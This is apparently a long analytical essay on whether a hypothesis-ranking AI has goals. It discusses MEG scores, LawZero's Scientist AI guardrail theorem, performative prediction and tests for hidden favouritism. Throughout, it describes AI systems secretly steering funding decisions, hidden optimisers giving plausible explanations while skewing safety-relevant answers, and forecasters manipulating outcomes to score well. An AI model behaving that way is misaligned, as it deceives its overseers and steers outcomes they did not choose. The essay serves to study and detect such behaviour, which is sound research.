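The theorem doesn't cover whether the funded project succeeds, if success requires the explanation to be true. The ranking carries information about which explanation is true, so it still helps to predict success after we know what the laboratory funded. A ranker that follows balanced evidence scores 0 for funding but 0.69 for the success of the funded project. To apply the theorem, we would have to add the truth to S, but the ranker already scores 0.69 for the truth and the funding together. A zero for funding therefore rules out only goals about consequences that don't depend on which explanation is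 true.

### Probability reports on a grid

Many rankers report probabilities instead of choosing a winner. Suppose the ranker reports the probability of A, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The utility is a quadratic score, the negative of the squared difference between the report and the truth, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if B is. This scoring rule is proper, and unlike the logarithmic score, its penalty is finite when an explanation reported as impossible turns out to be true.

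If the true probability is p, a report of q has an expected score of −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The best report is therefore the value closest to p, and the model's reports form a bell-shaped curve around p that narrows as β grows. A perfectly calibrated ranker, which reports 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, has the maximum goal-directedness of ln 11, or 2.40 nats. With 101 possible reports instead of 11, its goal-directedness would be ln 101, or 4.62 nats.

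So the same knowledge about the same two explanations scores 0.69, 2.40 or 4.62, depending on how finely the ranker expresses it. Comparing scores between systems with different outputs is therefore misleading. Suppose a ranker with 11 possible values reports the right one half the time, is 0.1 too high a quarter of the time and is 0.1 too low the rest of the time. This imperfect forecaster scores 1.33, almost twice as much as a ranker that always puts A first to get it funded, which is the behavior a designer fears.

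Ranking more explanations also raises the ceiling, but only for goals that are demanding enough. Ten explanations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, which gives a ceiling of 15.1 nats. If the evidence is conclusive and the utility depends only on whether the true explanation comes first, a tenth of the orders tie for best, and the highest possible score is ln 10, or 2.30. If the true explanation only has to be in the top five, half the orders tie for best, and the highest possible score falls to 0.69. As with the larger goal regions in CliffWorld, success at an easy task provides little evidence of goal-directedness.

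The grid also provides a test of the claim that a classifier trained on log likelihood has no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast such a classifier with one that artificially gives one class double weight, which they say does have a preference. If the quadratic score counts double whenever A is true, the best report is 2p / (1 + p), so on the 11-value grid the ranker reports 0.9 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness is 2.40 for the weighted score and 0.98 for the ordinary one.

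MEG therefore shows which score each classifier fits, but it doesn't support the claim that only one of them is goal-directed, because the ordinary classifier reaches the same ceiling for the ordinary score as the weighted classifier does for the weighted score. MEG also doesn't determine whether fitting an ordinary score should count as having a goal.

### What the score can miss

MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures the right variable. In the earlier example with 20 laboratories, if half fund the runner-up, a ranker that always gets A funded ranks A first only half the time. It scores 0 if the target is which explanation ranks first, and 0.69 if the target is which explanation gets funded.

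*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this dependence on a candidate goal is a strength because, if goals are partly a matter of interpretation, MEG at least makes the interpretation explicit. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude less favourably that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Both seem right about the ranker. The scores of 0 and 0.69 are each correct for their own target, but whoever uses them has to know that funding is the target to worry about.

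The score also depends on which inputs the ranker receives. Suppose a ranker follows balanced evidence on 99% of questions and puts A first on the other 1% regardless of the evidence. It puts A first 50.5% of the time overall, so its score for funding is about 0.00005 nats, compared with 0.69 nats on the 1% alone. If those questions have the most money at stake, the overall score is too low to reveal the behaviour that matters most.

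Similarly, the ranker that sorts by length scores 0.69 for getting A funded if A is always the longer explanation, but 0 if B is longer in half the cases.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an idealised system that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world. They assumed that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the setting where we observe it, and asked what we could then say about its choices in a new setting.

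In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. An observer wants to know what it would do for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite treatments for these patients. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observation rules out at least one action, and here it rules out neither treatment. Similarly, a MEG score from one set of questions can't guarantee how a ranker will behave once someone changes the setting.

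MEG compares the ranker with other policies, so calculating the score requires knowing what other rankings would have led to, as well as what the ranker output. A designer can run those policies in a simulation, where the true explanations are known. This is harder with a real laboratory, because we would need to know what it would have funded after rankings it never received. If the goal is accuracy on open scientific questions, there is also no answer to check the rankings against, because nobody yet knows which explanation is true.

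The calculation can also require too much computation. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on small problems, using a laptop, and say that it may be intractable in settings with many dimensions. A ranker that answers each question separately requires less computation, because its answer to one question doesn't affect the next. But if the utility function is defined over complete orders of ten explanations, the calculation still has to compare 3.6 million possible orders for each input.

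Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation assumes the rest of the environment doesn't adapt to the agent. They imagine two mice looking for the same cheese, each of which has to guess what the other will do. The assumption holds for the laboratory because its funding rule is fixed. But if the laboratory learned to distrust a ranker that favoured A, and the ranker anticipated this, we would also have to model the laboratory's reasoning to work out the value of a ranking. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this quickly becomes intractable.

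### Versions and alternatives since 2024

The dependence on the number of outputs is fairly simple to fix. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model performs with how well it could perform if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance, 1 means full goal-directedness, and a negative score means the model does worse than chance.

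If the laboratory's ranker can work out the posterior, following the evidence would score 1 for accuracy. Matching the posterior would score 0.6, because a 68% success rate is three fifths of the way from 50% to 80%. Reversing the evidence would score −1, whereas MEG gives it the same 0.69 as following the evidence. Adding more possible outputs wouldn't raise the maximum. A weak network could score 1 by making full use of its abilities, even if it often got the answer wrong. But someone has to measure those abilities separately, and a network that hid some of its ability would appear more goal-directed than it was.

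MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to a network's hidden states and calculating it after interventions on the environment. The second extension might separate true goals from goals that only happen to fit one set of inputs, but nobody seems to have published an interventional version yet. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervention-based tests, to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still leaves it to mathematicians to work out precise definitions that could measure an AI system's goals and beliefs.

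In the closest experiment, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed a language model's environment and checked whether its apparent goal still predicted its behaviour, though they didn't calculate MEG. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in a grid. They found no significant difference in how well it navigated when they reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

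In another version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Its accuracy was still 97.2%, so a measure that used only the intended goal would have made the model look almost perfectly goal-directed and hidden its tendency to move towards the key.

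## Does aiming at accuracy, or at a learned substitute for it, count as a goal?

A ranker that always follows the evidence has the highest possible goal-directedness towards accuracy, as measured by MEG, but LawZero holds that such a ranker has no goal at all. Both claims could be true if "goal" means something different in each.

LawZero treats a goal as a preference between outcomes in the environment. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this preference as breaking a symmetry, which they say requires a choice between the goal and plausible alternatives, such as its opposite. For example, a chess engine that tries to win has a preference because engineers could instead build one that tries to lose.

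On this view, an ordinary log-likelihood classifier has no preference, because its training counts every observation once and gives no answer special treatment. If engineers count every case of A twice, the classifier does have a preference, because nothing in the data justifies the extra weight.

Accuracy also has an opposite, since engineers could reward a ranker for being wrong. LawZero would presumably answer that accuracy is not an outcome in the environment. The ranker can't affect which explanation is true, so a report that matches the truth doesn't favour one state of the world over another.

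### What a double weight does

Under both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, counting A double turns a true probability p into a report q = 2p / (1 + p), so 0.50 becomes 0.67. In the laboratory, the report for A becomes 0.89 instead of 0.80 after a positive result, and 0.33 instead of 0.20 after a negative one.

The two test results are mirror images, and the ordinary classifier treats them symmetrically, giving A 0.80 after a positive result and B 0.80 after a negative one. The weighted classifier breaks this symmetry, giving A 0.89 after a positive result but B only 0.67 after a negative one. It ranks A first whenever A's true probability is above one third, exactly as a ranker with an accuracy goal and a bonus of one third for funding A would.

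However, unequal treatment shows a preference only if the explanations should be treated equally. A double weight doubles the odds on A, which is also the right correction if A is true twice as often as B in the cases where people use the classifier. The correct posteriors are then 0.89 and 0.67, and the unweighted classifier is biased. An ordinary log-likelihood classifier would learn to give the same reports from a dataset in which every case of A appeared twice. Fornasiere and colleagues call the double weight artificial, and their argument depends on this being true. But whether a weight is artificial depends on how it relates to the evidence, which nobody can tell from the classifier alone.

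The formal measures don't show which classifier is neutral either. MEG shows only which score each one fits. In the agents-and-devices comparison, the descriptions "it counts A double" and "it uses a prior of two thirds for A" tie. Under the causal definition, both classifiers are agents if the graph includes their training, because each would learn to give different reports if it were graded differently.

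A weight can also affect what a classifier learns, not just what it reports. *Misaligned by Design* examines classifiers that people train with unequal penalties for false positives and false negatives to reflect their priorities. In both of its main applications, training with a neutral loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards would be better. The proposed explanation is that a classifier has to learn how to classify as well as choose an answer, and the penalties affect both. If so, converting a weighted report back with p = q / (2 − q) would not recover what a neutral classifier would have learned. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep such weights out of training, whether or not a weight counts as a goal.

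### Training without feedback from consequences

A classifier can favour A without trying to change anything in the world. LawZero relies on consequence invariance to prevent the more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define consequence invariance in two ways.

Under the informal version, the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. Engineers could easily break the requirement on saved versions without noticing. Suppose the laboratory tests only the explanations it funds and keeps whichever version of the ranker had the most top picks confirmed. It then rewards versions that pick easily confirmed explanations.

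The formal version uses shuffles of the future. A permitted shuffle exchanges possible histories of the world for others with the same past and the same prior probability. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if its answer stays the same when we apply the shuffle σ to both the question y and its context x:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The Bayesian posterior has this property, because it depends only on the prior and on past data, and the shuffles change neither.

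In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The probability of going up equals the prediction that the system releases, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. A Predictor trying to bring the number to 10 could output 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. One permitted shuffle swaps up and down, so an invariant Predictor that outputs 0.75 at +5 must output 0.25 at −5. Invariance therefore rules out the strategy for reaching 10, which requires 0.75 at both.

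Invariance doesn't rule out steering the number towards 0, because the swap leaves that strategy unchanged. The protection is stronger if the number moves around a circle from a random starting point. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any particular one. In a real problem, the amount of protection depends on how many symmetries the problem has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

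They require invariance only of the training process, not of the trained Predictor, because a network with uneven errors would almost certainly fail. They grant that the training process's invariance is hard to certify from the outside, and they leave open exactly how the formal version relates to the informal one.

A loss that counts A double can be as consequence-invariant as one that doesn't, because the shuffles don't change the past, and the truth about A and B belongs to the past if it could have influenced the training data. Bengio and colleagues rule out the double weight with a separate requirement that only the Bayesian posterior has a training loss of zero.

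### What the 2026 theorem proves

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a network with random weights nor the ideal scientist that training is meant to produce has coherent goals. The difficulty is ensuring that the network doesn't acquire a goal during training.

Bengio and colleagues address this by bounding the chance of a dangerous Predictor. The designers specify a harmful event, and the guardrail withholds any answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of that event by a set amount or more. A Predictor is dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers would together raise those log-odds by more than a second limit, compared with never answering. This test uses probabilities from the honest posterior.

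The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. The bound uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

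The proof takes a weighted average over the bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The wider safety argument has the following main assumptions:

- The training data separate established facts from records of what somebody said, and nobody has selected the data to make the posterior cause a particular outcome.
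- The Predictor treats its released answers as interventions, and no training signal flows back through them.
- Only the Bayesian posterior has a training loss of zero.
- Training is consequence-invariant.
- The training loss gives enough weight to the questions that the guardrail asks.
- Any choice made outside the Predictor follows explicit, audited criteria.
- The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail.
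- C_bad is finite, and training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of arising at random.

The inequality needs only the last assumption. The others mostly support the claims that the two numbers are small and that the target of training is safe. These claims are the least certain part of the argument, because nobody can calculate either number directly, and a bound above 1 is uninformative.

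Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Real errors often have a common cause, though. One mistaken rule, such as treating any gradual change in a user's mood as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous Predictors might not be so rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find them would not prove it.

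LawZero presented *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The paper's theorem classifies Predictors by their effects, so it treats a Predictor with a hidden goal the same as one whose errors happen to have the same effects. It doesn't define a goal or show that the Predictor lacks one. It also leaves out harm from deliberate misuse and from several Predictors interacting.

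The paper's abstract ends with the caveat that these guarantees don't prevent someone from using the Predictor in an agentic system. The surrounding code can search databases or run tools for the Predictor, and it can consult an untrusted agent and use the Predictor as a check. But the argument no longer applies if engineers train the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions. The paper allows another learned component to choose the tools, but says that component's success should be defined as improving the training loss. The component would then choose actions to increase accuracy, so accuracy would be a goal for it even if it isn't one for the Predictor.

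### When accuracy gives a reason to steer

The case against LawZero begins with three formal measures. MEG, Biehl and Virgo's definition, and the causal definition can all attribute an accuracy goal to a system that only predicts. A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' LessWrong summary added an example from chess. Someone could train a network only to classify moves by quality. If someone then plays the moves it rates highest, the result is a chess player, although nothing inside the network has changed. It would be odd if relabelling "classifications" as "moves" could give the network a goal.

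One reply in the same discussion was that agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to cause certain outcomes. An agent therefore has to change its outputs when people plan to respond to them differently, while a system that answers by a criterion such as truth does not. The chess classifier would give the same ratings if someone started playing the worst-rated move, and a system that ranks hypotheses by the evidence would give the same order if the laboratory started funding the runner-up. The combined system in the chess example has a goal because the ratings concern winning and someone acts on them.

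A ranker that pursues long-term accuracy has a reason both to make the world more predictable and to gain information. In the laboratory, a second independent run of the test would raise an honest ranker's expected log score from −0.50 to −0.37, which would give a ranker pursuing long-term accuracy a reason to get more tests run. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of steering for the sake of accuracy, in which a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly.

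The Scientist AI's training target removes both of these reasons. The Predictor aims at the posterior given a fixed dataset rather than at the truth. If the posterior is 0.8 and the Predictor reports 0.8, neither a second test nor a more predictable world would bring it closer to its target. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system has no desire for understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. Even so, a system that actually pursued closeness to the posterior might have a reason to acquire more computing power.

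LawZero replies more broadly that any such steering requires the Predictor to choose its outputs for their effects, and that training never rewards this. LawZero counts a system as caring about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way. That seems too broad, because if someone asks how people will react to a forecast, the expected reaction ought to influence the answer. This influence is a problem only if the Predictor gives an answer because of what that answer will cause.

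But training may produce such choices without anyone intending it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described a spectrum of training methods, from rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years, which would almost certainly produce an agent, to grading each output directly, which is much less likely to. The same participant granted that an agent could still emerge by accident, since nobody understands training well enough to rule it out. According to another comment, if the less agentic method needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing might bring back some of the agency.

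Bengio and colleagues also accept that a hidden optimiser could form inside the network and give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would either show up in the explanations, which people can audit, or need the coordinated errors that their theorem covers. In the second case, their argument depends on the values of C_bad and R_shell, which nobody can yet calculate.

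### Is "fit minus length" a goal?

A ranker may also aim at something other than accuracy. Suppose it has learned to score each explanation by how well it fits the evidence, minus a penalty for length. In the laboratory, a positive result favours A by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If A is 20 words longer than B and the penalty is 0.1 nats per word, B ranks first by 0.61 nats.

Maximising this score doesn't show that the ranker has a goal, because any deterministic ranker maximises some function of its evidence and output. For a similar reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful.

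Penalising complicated utility functions wouldn't exclude this criterion, because fit minus length is a simple function. If we instead leave the ranker's outputs out of the utility function, only the fit and length of the explanations remain, and the ranker can't affect those, so its MEG is zero.

A learned preference for short explanations may be part of the posterior that the designers wanted, rather than a mistake. The logarithm of the posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, the posterior ranks explanations by log likelihood minus 0.69 nats for each bit of length. Bengio and colleagues give a prior that favours short descriptions as an example of what the Scientist AI could use.

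Three further conditions would make it reasonable to call a learned criterion a goal.

We must first be able to state the criterion without referring to the ranker's outputs. "Whatever it ranks first" fails this condition. A score of fit minus length meets it, because someone who had never seen the rankings could calculate the fit from the likelihoods and count the words.

The criterion also has to predict rankings on new inputs, especially where it disagrees with other plausible criteria. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, and what would happen if it were cream cheese. For the ranker, the length of an explanation could mean its number of words, characters or assumptions. These usually rise together, so to separate wording from assumptions, a designer could rewrite an explanation in fewer words with the same assumptions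 and see whether it moves up the ranking.

The last condition is that the ranker chooses its outputs as a means to satisfying the criterion. A ranker that sorts by fit minus length doesn't meet this condition, because the ranking doesn't change any explanation's fit or length. A ranker whose goal was to get the laboratory to work on short explanations would meet it. It would put the shorter of two explanations first if the laboratory funds the top explanation, and second if the laboratory funds the runner-up.

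Accuracy on a settled question can easily meet the first two conditions. It meets the third only while training continues, because the network is then learning to give whichever reports get the best grade. Once frozen, a ranker that keeps reporting the posterior regardless of the grade is no longer using its reports as a means to accuracy. But a frozen ranker would meet all three conditions, with long-run accuracy as its goal, if it put an explanation first because the laboratory would then run a more informative test.

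## What would its outputs have to show to change the verdict?

For a frozen ranker that follows balanced evidence, the agents-and-devices comparison ends in a tie, the causal definition classifies the ranker as not an agent, and MEG is at its maximum when the goal being tested is accuracy and zero when it is funding. Four tests of the ranker's outputs could change these results, mostly by revealing an outcome goal.

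### Do the errors favour one outcome?

In a small problem, a designer can calculate the exact posterior and compare the ranker's scores with it. Researchers already make such comparisons with transformers, the type of network behind language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests them on problems with a known posterior and too many cases to memorise. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a trained transformer comes very close to the exact Bayesian answer on problems where the right prior is one of 2, 5 or 10 candidates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers' results often stayed close to those of slow, accurate sampling methods, even when the test data differed from the training data.

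The last two comparisons use a measure of distance, such as the mean squared difference, that is the same whether the errors favour A or B. Someone looking for a goal would also have to record the direction of each error. The table gives the probability that each of four rankers would report for A if the laboratory funded whichever explanation got the higher probability.

| Ranker | Posterior 0.20 | Posterior 0.45 | Posterior 0.55 | Posterior 0.80 |
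|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident (squares the odds) | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Uses a prior of 0.6 for A instead of 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Values accuracy, with a small bonus for funding A | 0.20 | just above 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The last ranker loses the squared error of its report and gains 0.01 if A gets the money. It inflates its report only when the posterior is between 0.4 and 0.5, where a small increase is enough to get A the money.

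The overconfident ranker makes large errors, but they favour neither explanation and change no ranking, so its MEG for funding stays at zero. The last two rankers sometimes put A first when B is more probable, which raises their MEG for funding. In the earlier example with 20 test results, a ranker that wrongly put A first four times would put A first 70% of the time and score 0.08 nats.

We couldn't tell the wrong prior from the bonus using only the rankings, but we can using the reported probabilities. A wrong prior shifts every report, so it can't explain a ranker that is accurate everywhere except just below 0.5. In the agents-and-devices comparison, this moves the odds only a little towards a goal, because "report the posterior, but round anything from 0.4 to 0.5 up" is also a short rule.

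The most sensitive problems are exact ties. If A and B are equally probable, putting A first does not reduce accuracy, so even a very weak preference for funding A would decide the order. Arghal and colleagues used a similar design for their language model in a grid, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in a matching grid without a key. A ranker may also break ties by position or length, so the designer would have to swap the positions and lengths of A and B.

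### The same evidence with a different use

If a ranker rounds up in order to get A funded, it should round to a different number when the laboratory changes its funding threshold. If the threshold moved to 0.7, the ranker with the bonus would raise reports between 0.6 and 0.7 to just above 0.7, while the fixed rounding rule would still raise reports between 0.4 and 0.5.

The second test therefore repeats the same evidence with different descriptions of how people will use the scores. In the first version the laboratory funds the top explanation, in the second it funds the runner-up, and in the third nobody uses the scores. The result would favor changing the verdict if A's score rose in the first version, fell in the second and matched the posterior in the third.

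That result would change the causal verdict from "not an agent" to "agent with an outcome goal", provided the modeller treats the description as how the ranker learns about the laboratory. It would also move the agents-and-devices comparison towards an agent, since one goal predicts all the changes. MEG for funding would also rise, because the ranker would get A funded under both rules more often than the evidence justifies. If the scores don't change, the causal verdict stays the same, but the ranker may not have treated the descriptions as true.

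Changes in wording can also move scores when no goal is involved. Language models that grade text are probably the closest widely used relatives of a hypothesis ranker. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale given to such a model, keeping the text, instructions, criteria and model the same. Even small changes could substantially alter the distribution of scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight models the same 20 texts with and without information about earlier scoring. The extra information lowered the scores that seven of the models gave. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case the researchers tested.

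Neither study changed what the scores were for, but they show that a difference between two descriptions is weak evidence by itself. A difference is stronger evidence if it reverses when the funding rule reverses and follows A when the designer swaps the names of the explanations.

A description can also change how much of its ability a model uses. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance, while encouragement improved it. A ranker told that nobody will use its scores might therefore become less accurate. Its errors would then fall on both sides of the posterior, whereas an outcome goal would shift the scores in favour of one explanation.

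### Changing how often the evidence favours A

The third test changes the mix of questions. It mainly affects the MEG score for funding, because an honest ranker can look biased when most of the evidence favours A. The table compares three rankers, with this score in brackets.

| Ranker | Evidence favours A in 90% of cases | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | A first 90% (0.37) | 50% (0) | 10% (0.37) |
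| Always puts A first on a fifth of questions, follows the evidence on the rest | 92% (0.41) | 60% (0.02) | 28% (0.10) |
| Always puts A first | 100% (0.69) | 100% (0.69) | 100% (0.69) |

When the evidence mostly favours A, the first two rankers are hard to tell apart. When it mostly favours B, the honest ranker even has the higher score, because it nearly always gets B funded. The most useful result is how much the rate of putting A first changes with the evidence. From the first column to the last, that rate falls by 80 percentage points for the honest ranker and 64 for the partly biased one, but doesn't change for the ranker that always favours A.

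The test also helps the agents-and-devices comparison reject a goal. Over 100 cases, describing the honest ranker as trying to get A funded takes 35.1 nats if the evidence favours A 90 times and 71.4 nats if the evidence is balanced. Describing it as trying to be accurate takes 4.6 nats either way, so balancing the evidence makes the funding goal a much worse explanation.

The causal verdict doesn't change, because even a formula for the posterior responds to a new prior.

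The designer should select questions by their evidence, not by their answers. Choosing more questions with positive test results doesn't change the posterior for any question, but choosing more whose answer is A changes the prior, so an honest ranker given this information should put A first more often.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

So far, the truth about A and B has been settled before the ranker answers. But many predictions affect the event they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such a prediction may make itself false or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves.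 In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with two possible answers. A newspaper publishes an AI's probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run then becomes

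f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. Here 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper prints 10%, few people panic and the risk is 10%, but if it prints 90%, many people panic and the risk is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but printing 90% is much worse for the bank.

A proper scoring rule doesn't settle which forecast to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast can't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If the forecast can affect the event, the best-scoring forecast may not be honest. In the bank example, the expected squared error is 0.09 for forecasts of 10% and 90%, but 0.054 for a forecast of 100%, which would make the real probability of a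 run 94.6%. The forecaster scores best by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the usual case. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. If f varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0% or 100%. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about.

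With two outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, a special scoring rule can make this error as small as the designer likes. But such rules have to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on one might predict poorly where the penalty is light. With three or more outcomes, as when a ranker compares many explanations, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

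### Which self-consistent answer does the ranker give?

The fourth test uses this ambiguity. Suppose the ranker reports the probability that the laboratory will declare A confirmed, and the report affects how hard the laboratory works on A. The designer builds two mirror-image versions. The self-consistent answers are 30%, 60% and 90% in one and 10%, 40% and 70% in the other, with f changed to match.

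| How the ranker chooses | Answers 30%, 60%, 90% | Answers 10%, 40%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50% and repeatedly corrects its report to the probability it would cause | 30% | 70% |
| Takes the self-consistent answer with the best expected score | 90% | 10% |
| Takes the self-consistent answer that makes A's confirmation most likely | 90% | 70% |

A ranker that reports 90% and 70% is favouring A, since neither its starting point nor its score would lead to both answers. Its MEG for getting A confirmed rises, and the agents-and-devices comparison counts its reports as evidence of an outcome goal. A ranker that reports 90% and 10% doesn't favour A, but it does pursue accuracy by choosing reports that change the world in ways that improve its score. Under the causal definition, it too would count as an agent if the modeller treats the description of the laboratory's reaction as the ranker's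 way of learning about that reaction.

The first ranker is the least worrying. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods produce behaviour like this because they hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast. The ranker then reaches a self-consistent answer that depends on where it started, not on what it would gain.

Even so, a ranker could pass this test with self-consistent answers that are of no use to the laboratory. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that calibrated predictions are always possible when predictions shape outcomes, but gives examples in which they explain none of the variation between cases.

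### Training that rewards a change in the inputs

Engineers can produce the second kind of ranker by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods reward a network for changing its own future inputs.

In one test, a network predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step. A network fails the test to the extent that it gives up accuracy now for an easier task later. Networks passed after ordinary training but often failed after population-based training, which trains several networks side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failure was especially common with many networks and frequent replacement. The replacement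 step can favour networks that happened to make their own task easier, even though the ordinary training step never rewards this.

In the other test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round, so a system trained only on immediate reward should defect. Again, ordinary training passed and population-based training often failed. But Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though there was no selection between networks. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so cooperating seemed to bring the reward that came from having cooperated in the previous round.

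Krueger and colleagues tried moving each network to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of its actions would go to another network. In most of these small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

These results are old and the networks were tiny, but they support the Scientist AI's requirement of consequence invariance, which applies to choosing among saved versions of a network as well as to the loss. For a ranker, they matter for the causal verdict when the graph includes training, because a selection step that rewards easier future questions adds an arrow from the laboratory's behaviour to the ranker's policy.

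Later work approached the problem through the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating a two-outcome event, and proposed a simple class of rules that deters them in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues then found the limits of this approach for three or more outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the wider field's aim as finding algorithms that do well on the data their own predictions produce. That aim is risky for a ranker meant to have no goals, because it can do well by steering the data.

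### What behavioural experiments have measured

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed policies. They generated 10,000 small worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They calculated the best policy for a random reward in half of the worlds and used random policies in the other half. They then tried classifiers in a taxi simulation, where they had less success. When they altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxis got stuck in loops, the policies should have looked less goal-directed, but the ratings hardly changed.

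Their experiment on language models used internal activity rather than behaviour. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) or on only a few random ones. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could tell them apart with more than 70% accuracy, including on a different set of problems. Sparse feedback is only a stand-in for having a goal, so this result is weak evidence of what the models were pursuing.

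To use the method on a ranker, a designer would have to replace the training examples. One group could be rankers trained for accuracy, and the other rankers trained to get a chosen explanation funded. The classifier might then learn to recognise favouritism in the outputs, although it could miss kinds that the example rankers weren't trained to show.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures behaviour more directly. It tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since superseded. The tests used a simulated world of 3, 4 or 5 blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was 5 to 10 cm tall. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

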